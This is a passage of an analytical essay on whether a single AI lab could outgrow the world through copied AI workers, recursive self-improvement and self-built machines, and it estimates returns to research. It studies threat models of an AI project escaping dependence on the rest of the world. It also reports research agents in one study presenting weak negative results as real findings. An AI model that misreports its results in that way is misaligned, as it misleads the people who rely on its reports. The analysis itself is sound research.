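Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, though he relied on experience rather than detailed evidence. If that is right, a project depends on the rest of the world for data it can't easily make itself. Labs pay outside experts to write training material, and nanochat was trained on a curated collection of other people's educational text. Byrnes expects his new kind of AI not to need such data.

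A commenter on an earlier version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes's count leaves out large gains, mainly from training models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training greatly improved models' mathematics and programming. Byrnes lists it separately because he doesn't think efficiency is the right measure for it. The commenter has a point, since a small model with this training can do things that much larger models without it could not.

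### How soon rivals caught up

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading lab regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. He described frequent gains of about 1.2 times, occasional gains of about 2 times and rare gains of about 10 times, and guessed that together they amounted to about fourfold a year. At that pace, a secret 1.2-fold gain equals about seven weeks of the field's progress, a twofold gain six months, and a tenfold gain 20 months. Byrnes suspects that the fourfold figure counts some hardware gains twice. If so, the field moves more slowly, and each secret gain equals a longer period of its progress.

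Rival AI developers have usually caught up with an advance within about a year. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI, then a much smaller organization, released its first GPT model a year later. Competitors took roughly a year to match GPT-4 after its release in March 2023. OpenAI introduced a model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable one and described its method.

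The cost of catching up also falls quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. At 20-fold, a model that took $100 million of compute to train would take $5 million to match a year later. Part of this fall comes from developers training small models on the output of larger ones, so a leader that kept its best model to itself would slow its followers down.

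These delays help show when Byrnes's scenario would stay confined to one project. If a new kind of AI took two years to go from unimpressive to superintelligent, rivals four to twelve months behind would have time to catch up, provided they knew what to copy. If it took a week, even a four-month lead would be decisive.

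## What changes when the workers are copies of one program

Even without a secret method, a project could outgrow its need for other people if it owned a program that could do their jobs. People trade their labour because skills are hard to acquire. Each person needs years to learn a profession, can master only one or two, and takes the skill with them when they leave. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer can quickly copy. With a good enough model, a project could have copies working as an accountant, a chemist and a patent lawyer on the same afternoon without hiring anyone.

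### Paying for training once

The full cost of an hour's work is the cost of running the worker for that hour plus a share of the cost of training:

cost per hour = *c* + *F*/*H*,

where *c* is the wage, or the chips and electricity, *F* is the cost of training, and *H* is the number of hours worked after it. Suppose a surgeon's training costs $400,000 and a career lasts 80,000 hours. Training then adds $5 to each hour, and a second surgeon costs another $400,000 to train. For an AI model, *H* counts the hours of every copy. If a model costs $1 billion to train and its copies work 10 billion hours, training adds 10 cents an hour, and an extra copy adds nothing to *F*.

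Using copies of one program as workers weakens one of the main reasons to specialize. A village can't support a full-time pin sharpener because the skill would sit idle most of the year. If a model has learned tax law along with everything else, its owner loses nothing by using that skill for only ten minutes a year. A project could therefore keep every skill in-house, even those it rarely used.

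Copying reduces a project's need to buy other people's labour, but by the same formula it makes selling its own more profitable, because sales spread the training bill over more hours. A project that ran 10,000 copies around the clock for a year, all for its own use, would get about 88 million hours of work, and a $1 billion training bill would add more than $11 to the cost of each. If that project and a lab that sells 10 billion hours were each willing to spend $1 on training per hour of work, the project could afford an $88 million model and the lab a $10 billion one.

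People already use AI in place of specialists. *Work at the frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI study of how people use ChatGPT at work, found that 43.5% of the messages tied to a particular occupation concerned tasks that traditionally belong to an occupation other than the user's. Users at small firms did relatively more of this, perhaps because small firms are less likely to employ the right specialist. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, reported in Epoch AI's research collection *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

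Neither figure shows that the AI did the job as well as the specialist would have. These users also haven't become self-sufficient, because a firm that replaces a contractor with ChatGPT still depends on an outside supplier. Only the company that owns the AI has brought the work in-house.

### How many copies the chips can run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates how large a workforce one company's chips could support. It puts the computing that OpenAI used to run its models, not counting training, at the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for roughly 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed somewhere between 100 and 600 billion calculations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. From these figures and a separate count of ChatGPT messages, Epoch AI estimated about 19 trillion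 tokens a day.

It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the thinking of about 80 million people. But a model may use far more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

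UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. On the central estimate, one company's chips could run about 7 million digital workers, nearly as many as the world has researchers and about 700 times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at frontier labs. The estimate is extremely uncertain, ranging from less than 5% of the world's researchers to about 34 times their number. It also covers only tasks that the models can do, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as 7 million human jobs.

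Epoch AI later estimated that the capacity of all AI chips sold to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. At that rate, 7 million digital workers would become 32 million a year later. This is theoretical capacity. When Epoch AI tested Nvidia's GB300 on a real model, it got about half of what it had calculated. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's collection, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

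A small project could afford very little of this. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour-long programming task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. If the project spent its entire $100 million a year on such work, it would get as much done as 5,000 to 50,000 people, compared with the 500 to 1,000 engineers it could hire. Research costs more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic spent about $22 per agent-hour in an experiment with automated researchers. At that price, $100 million would keep about 520 agents running for a year.

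A project that wants to outgrow everyone else also needs a large share of all the copies, not just a large number of them. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A few months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million, or roughly 7% of that total. Everyone else's chips could therefore run about 13 times as many copies of a similar model as OpenAI's could.

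Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully do the work of the leading human researchers, automated researchers will outnumber them by orders of magnitude. That may be true at the leading lab, but rivals with chips would multiply their workforces too once their models could do the same work. Copying therefore puts one project ahead only while its program can do jobs that rival programs can't.

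### Workers who think faster

Copies could also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. At that speed, a copy would do nearly a year's thinking in a week. *Counting AGIs* quotes an essay in which Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

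How much this speeds up a project depends on how much of its time goes into thinking. If a share *w* of the time goes into waiting for machines, deliveries or experiments, and only the thinking gets 50 times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/50).

With *w* at 20%, the project goes 4.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 5 times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements one after another.

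Waiting for people also slows a project down. In June 2026, Anthropic described a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic also said that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at the company. So fast copies give a project a reason to stop consulting outsiders, but they don't speed up delivery of a part that only an outsider makes.

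### Coordination among copies

A group of people stops dividing its work more finely when the added difficulty of coordinating outweighs the gain, as Becker and Murphy argued. That limit might be much higher for copies of one program. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and background information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He thinks this could cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers that a project can usefully employ at once. Copies would also presumably not leave to start a rival company, which is one way ideas spread from a firm.

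Copies of one program may also have the same goals, so the project would spend less on supervising them than a firm spends on its staff. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organizing one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market. Lower coordination costs among copies should therefore make a firm that uses them larger. But AI agents could make the market cheaper to use, by comparing suppliers, drafting contracts and checking deliveries, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

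Copies of one program may lose the advantage of being identical once they specialize. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, another LessWrong post, claims that copies will collaborate better than people because they can understand each other's writing and share fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. One objector replies that fine-tuning a model for one task makes it slightly worse at others, so nobody can merge a million separately fine-tuned copies into one model with all their skills. He adds that having the same brain doesn't guarantee understanding, since he sometimes can't understand in the morning the code he wrote the night before.

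Identical workers also make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that 100 copies of a model as clever as Einstein could have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and his fellow physicist Niels Bohr, because the copies would have much the same biases. A standard formula from statistics shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose *n* copies each judge how promising a research plan is, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two copies' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Their average judgment is then only as reliable as that of

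*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With *ρ* at just 0.1, a million copies are worth ten independent judges. A project that relied only on its own copies would lose the variety that it gets from outsiders, although Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### Whether minds can trade with one another

If copies share knowledge easily and different AIs can't, a project's gains will stay inside it. Yudkowsky argued for this in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (3 December 2008). He did not expect a population of narrow AIs that could match people only by trading with one another. The human brain has specialized parts that pass information along something like production lines, and most human abilities draw on many of them. An AI that matched people only at biology research would be like a world economy that could make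 toasters but not light bulbs.

He also thought that AIs with different designs would find it hard to sell each other knowledge. A programmer in 2008 could get raw data, such as records of chess games, but nobody sold ready-made knowledge that a new program could use. Even two AIs with the same source code would develop different concepts if they learned separately. If both saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on what they saw, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Improvements to an AI's code would be equally hard to pass on, so most would stay with the AI that made them. He made an exception for a family of similar AIs built to share what they learned, which is close to what a lab with many copies would have.

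People would be in the worst position, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Yudkowsky compared humanity to a country "that no one can invest in". Economists might reply with David Ricardo's 1817 principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can then concentrate on what it does best. Yudkowsky answered that trade itself takes effort, since someone has to explain the task, supervise the work and check the result. He argued that a very fast AI would not spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a person who would probably get the answer wrong.

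Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles, as when some cars ran on steam, and then converge on a few as people learn what works. Groups that share standards can build on each other's improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. He wrote that researchers' visions were incompatible because visionaries' ideas always are, while commercial developers try much harder to make their software fit together. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data, Hanson said that babies inherit a sense of which patterns matter and that adults then tell them a great deal. He wrote that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

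Hanson was right about convergence. Besides the transformer, rival labs share many of the same programming tools and public text collections. Developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, so the ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008 is now available and fairly up to date. The best open-weight model in October 2026, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several general tests, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

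He was wrong about raw data, because language models use a general-purpose method to learn mostly from ordinary text. But that text is the human heritage he had in mind, and no lab could have written it alone.

Yudkowsky's point about concepts holds for the inside of a model, since engineers can't generally cut a skill out of one lab's model and paste it into another's. But one model can learn from another's written output, using ordinary language instead of the special language he thought AIs would need. He had written that his argument would hold unless the field changed drastically, which it did. When a lab's gains stay inside it today, it is mainly because the lab keeps them secret, not because rivals couldn't use them.

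His argument about people is harder to judge. Nobody can upgrade a brain, but people can use a better AI without understanding it, as ChatGPT's users do, so humanity is not yet like a country that can't adopt new technology. Waiting for people also wastes less computing than he suggests, because a current model does almost none while it waits for a reply. But his reasoning could still apply to future systems. If checking a person's work cost more than having another copy do it, AI companies might keep trading with one another but stop buying human labour.

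### What teams of agents have done

The evidence on teams of agents is recent and mixed. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian trade report from July 2026, describes a game that researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents play. Each agent saw only part of a national flag, and the team had to agree on the country. The game ended when at least 85% of the agents agreed for three rounds in a row, or when they ran out of steps. Teams of about 16 did best. Smaller teams could not gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. One guessing game can't establish the best size for a research team, but it shows that agents that communicate freely can still fail to agree.

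In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reviewed experiments with larger teams and concluded that extra agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. In the clearest data, each tenfold increase in agents brings the same small gain as the last, or a smaller one. He admits that there are few such experiments and that the results may change.

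Suppose output on a single problem rises with the number of agents to the power 0.2, one of the rates Naam uses as an illustration. Then 10,000 agents would achieve about 6 times as much as one agent, and 7 million would achieve about 23 times as much. A workforce 700 times larger would therefore produce less than 4 times as much. Naam thinks the real returns on hard problems may be weaker still.

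The most impressive case is OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. That is about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Naam objects that the agent count doesn't measure what the extra agents contributed. Without a smaller team's attempt at the same problem, nobody can tell whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

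A project might still be able to do without trade even if adding agents brings weak returns on one hard problem, because an economy consists mostly of separate jobs. Naam notes that twice as many agents can do twice as many independent jobs. A project that wanted to replace its accountants, engineers and chemists would need copies that could each do one of those jobs well enough alone. It would need the strongest teams only for problems that nobody outside the project had solved.

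Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this for one demanding job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

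The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, but they dropped these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

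Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues published one of the agents' papers so that other experts can judge it, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. When they reran one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared, so adding a rival lab's model to the team would not have solved the problem.

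The agents also sent their drafts to a helper agent and to outside AI tools for dozens of rounds of review. No review recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents added caveats to their findings but kept the same approach. Other AIs could supply the criticism, but none of the agents had the judgment to start again, so a project staffed by them would still have needed people to make that decision.

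## Whether a lab's AI research can feed on itself

Agents that can't yet run a research project alone may still help improve the model they run on. If AI finds a way to do the same work with less computing, the same chips can run more AI researchers to look for further savings. This software feedback loop needs no new factories or staff, so it is the process most likely to give a lone project a lasting lead. In its complete form, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this hasn't happened yet, isn't inevitable, and would require enough computing power.

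### When the loop speeds up

Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Suppose AI does all of a lab's research and the lab's stock of chips is fixed. What happens next depends on one number:

*r* = doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research.

Cumulative research is all the work done so far, leaving out duplicated effort. Doubling it takes as much work as everything that came before, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. If *r* is 1, each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers at the lab, so the next doubling takes just as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below.

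One estimate of *r* for language models is 1.89. If the first doubling of research takes a year, the second takes six and a half months and the third three and a half. At that rate of speedup, infinitely many doublings would fit into 26 months, so real software must reach some limit before then. An estimate for chess programs is 0.83. If the first doubling again takes a year, the second takes 13.5 months and the third 15. The first ten doublings take 18 years, compared with ten years at a constant pace.

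Yudkowsky argued in December 2008 that a loop like this should either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The algebra supports him, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call steady growth a "knife-edge" between the other two outcomes. Near the threshold, though, both outcomes arrive slowly. With *r* at 1.07, each doubling takes only 5% less time than the last. With *r* at 0.83, efficiency still rises about 300-fold in those 18 years.

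The value of *r* can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that are easiest to test, until little improvement is left. For example, if a piece of code already runs a chip at 50% of its top speed, its efficiency can at most double.

Hanson pointed out that feedback gives a project no edge if its rivals have it too. Rival labs with similar models can run the same loop, but how much a head start matters depends on *r*. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path three months behind and learns nothing from the leader. With *r* at 1.89, the leader's software is 26% more efficient at the start and nearly seven times as efficient two years later. With *r* at 0.83, the leader's advantage shrinks from 17% to 13% in two years and to 7% in ten. So the loop turns a short lead into a large one only if *r* is above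 the threshold and rivals can't copy the leader's methods.

Those figures assume that leader and rival have the same number of chips. A lab with twice the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and in late 2025 everyone else combined had about 13 times as many chips as OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in May 2026 that frontier labs still didn't use most of the world's AI computing. Rivals that pooled their chips and research could run the loop faster than any single lab, though competing companies have little reason to share everything.

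### Estimates of the return

Nobody can observe *r* directly, because no lab has handed all its research to AI. Researchers estimate it from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this for several kinds of software in a 2025 paper for Forethought and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden used 1.2 as their central value in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also modelled how much AI would speed up research at first, how much parallel workers duplicate one another's work, and how far software is from its limits.

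The two Forethought papers aren't independent confirmation of each other, because both draw heavily on one set of earlier estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, as Davidson and Houlden say. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published separate figures for language models and computer vision in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these with his own estimate.

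| Estimate | Field | *r* | Range | Each doubling of research, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13% longer |
| Tadepalli | AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 13% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 16% shorter |
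| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 46% shorter |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the evidence doesn't show whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

Tadepalli, of the research centre GovAI, points out that the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running models, while most earlier estimates measure the cost of training them. His main source tracks the falling price of open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. With the effect of better hardware removed, the data show efficiency rising 3.2-fold a year. He combines this with three estimates based on training and gets 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Staff at the leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings, so efficiency doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

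Tadepalli's result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency progress is right. One of his four sources counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and it shows a gain of about 9% a year. Using only that figure, *r* would be about 0.1 and each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, more than all his other inputs together. He also notes that his data cover different periods, with price data running from April 2024 to November 2025 and staff figures starting in late 2022.

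### Research tasks that AI can't do

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all the research. Economists' standard model of innovation goes further and assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. However many AI copies the lab runs, its research output can't exceed

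*L* / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − *s*)),

where *L* is what the human staff would produce alone, *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *s* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With his value of 0.61 for *s*, AI that can do half of the tasks raises output at most sixfold, and AI that can do 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. If *s* is zero, meaning that extra work on one task never makes up for a shortage on another, the limits are twofold and tenfold.

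The loop's second condition is therefore that AI must take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates this from the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing. He estimates the return on this side at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, where anything above 1 is enough.

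He then drew random values for all his inputs 200,000 times from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency improved too slowly. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are his own summary of noisy data.

The figure of 3.45 is probably too favourable, because it rests on the assumption that only length makes a task hard. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did days of engineering without help but abandoned their best ideas within hours, so judgment doesn't seem to improve as fast as the length of task a model can finish. The figure could also be wrong in the other direction, because Tadepalli's model doesn't separately account for AI with better research judgment than any person, which some forecasters expect to matter most.

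### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which Tadepalli leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run half as many experiments of a given size.

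Whether that slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this with two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their main model implies that thinking is a strong substitute for computing, so the loop could continue on fixed chips. Their alternative model accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing as AI models grow. It implies that extra thinking hardly replaces computing, so AI researchers without more chips would add very little. Whitfill and Wu caution that their data on research computing and wages are limited, and their results don't establish which model is right.

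Forethought responds that better algorithms have also reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. This is true when researchers test ideas on a model of a given ability, but not when a test has to be nearly as large as the lab's biggest training run. A lab with fixed chips would put as much computing into its biggest run as before, so it could run no more tests of that size.

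The pessimistic version has some historical support, since many past software gains appeared only as developers used more computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's ability is *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. If *T* is 100 and *A* rises from 50 to 100, ability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further adds nothing until the lab gets more chips. The researchers add that labs may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were expanding their computing and had little reason to look for other kinds. A lab that knew its chips were fixed might look for different algorithms.

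### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many tests. Research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the next model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort again, which means roughly 15% more effort per point.

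Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey, staff said a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came with the 16 points, each point added about 9%. Another 4.5 points would then raise research effort by about half, less than the doubling required for the loop. Staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to pass the threshold.

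The true figure is probably below 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and because staff work is only part of what goes into research. They also cite METR's survey of technical workers, who reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. If the real gain was twofold, each point added only 4%.

But an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent increase, and the loop is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli's 49% is consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak today, because he asks what would happen in the long run if recent rates of progress continued.

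### Measurements from inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its own model, Claude. Staff sorted the work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. The company then rated each kind on Epoch AI's six-step scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest step, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

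The index measures who does the work, not how much faster research goes. If the tasks that Claude leads took no staff time and nothing else changed, research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, and people still spend time supervising those tasks. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company lists this as a problem, along with the lack of a standard method. Because Anthropic published only totals, outsiders can't check the ratings task by task.

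Anthropic has been more cautious about speed. It estimated that staff productivity gains would have to be about ten times larger than those it had observed to double its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate, arguing that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough.

The two positions are closer than they seem. If waiting for experiments takes 49% of a lab's research time and AI can't shorten it, staff need to work about 40 times as fast to double the overall pace. If waiting takes 37.5%, they need to work only five times as fast. Nobody outside the labs knows the real share precisely enough to choose between these figures. The share affects both how fast the feedback loop runs and how much a lab gains by buying more chips.

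OpenAI made a bolder claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, or about $150,000 over a working year.

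Much of this measures how much the agents are used, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as use. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but the company had also acquired many more chips, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from agents.

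In August, OpenAI restricted research on GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, for safety reasons. The computing given to one kind of training for Astra and similar models fell by 59% in a week. Within days, researchers had moved enough chips to training other models to make up about 85% of the fall, as one would expect if they have more ideas than computing to test them.

These companies choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that labs also report how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. The budget figure would help settle how far chips limit the feedback loop.

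### What a closed lab would run short of

Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include money. A better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which help to make the next model better. With these loops included, growth accelerates if

software loop + sales that pay for training chips and data + sales that pay for research chips > 1.

A lab that sells nothing has only the software loop, which has a strength of about 0.56 on the 9% figure. A lab with customers could add the 0.44 needed to reach the threshold of 1 if each extra point on the index raised its revenue, and its spending on training chips, by about 7%. That isn't absurd, since lab revenues have roughly tripled each year, but much of that growth may come from customers who are only now taking up existing models. Loops through sales are also slower than loops through software because they require new data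 centres. Still, a lab that trades could pass the threshold while an otherwise identical closed lab fell short.

Electricity would be the most urgent need. A million H100 chips and their cooling draw more than a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The loop would stop as soon as the power did, unless the lab had its own power station and fuel. To get more power, the lab would need other people's consent as well as their equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

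Money would run out next. Labs cover most of their spending with money from investors, who invest because they expect future sales. A lab with $30 billion in the bank and bills of $5 billion a month could run for six months without sales or new investment. After that, it would lose any computers it rented.

If the lab stopped buying chips, those it owned would keep working for years, but its share of the world's computing would fall quickly because global capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A lab that started with 7% of all AI chips would have about 2% after one year and 0.6% after two. To match rivals that kept buying, its software would have to improve 3.3 times as much as theirs every year. With *r* at 1.89 and a first doubling that takes a year, its efficiency would rise 3.7-fold in that year, but its rivals' software would be improving too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says shortages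 of chips and energy could stall AI progress, though it thinks this unlikely.

Data might last longest, because text that a lab has already collected doesn't wear out. The lab would lose the outside experts it pays to write new training material. Its AI could replace some of them in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but would have more trouble in medicine or law, where checking usually takes a person. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could get better at improving algorithms at an accelerating rate, but not at most other work. A closed lab in that position would have AI that kept getting better at making software, but it could not outgrow an economy that consists mostly of other goods and services.

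How long the lab would have to hold out depends on *r* and on how fast its AI researchers work at the start. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take on a fixed set of chips if only the difficulty of finding new ideas slowed progress.

| *r* | If the first doubling of research takes a year | If it takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 25 years | 25 months |
| 1.07 | 7.7 years | 8 months |
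| 1.89 | 25 months | 2 months |

The first column is close to the recent pace, since cumulative research at the leading labs has been doubling in a little under a year. The second assumes that AI makes research about twelve times as fast from the first day, far more than any lab has reported. A lab with enough money for six months would reach the thousandfold gain in only one of the six cases, the one that combines that speed-up with the highest estimate of *r*.

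## Whether one project could build its own machines

A lab that stops buying chips falls behind rivals that keep buying them. It wouldn't need to buy any if it owned machines that could make chips, power stations and more machines. A production system's *closure* is the share of its own parts, by value, that it can make. A workshop that makes its own lathes except for the electronic controllers, which account for a tenth of a lathe's value, has a closure of 0.9.

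### Why the last missing parts matter

Let *c* be a project's closure, so that each dollar of new equipment needs 1 − *c* dollars of parts from outside. If outsiders supply parts worth *M* dollars a year, the project can add at most

*M* / (1 − *c*)

dollars of equipment a year, however fast its own machines work. With *c* at 0.99 and *M* at $1 billion, the ceiling is $100 billion a year.

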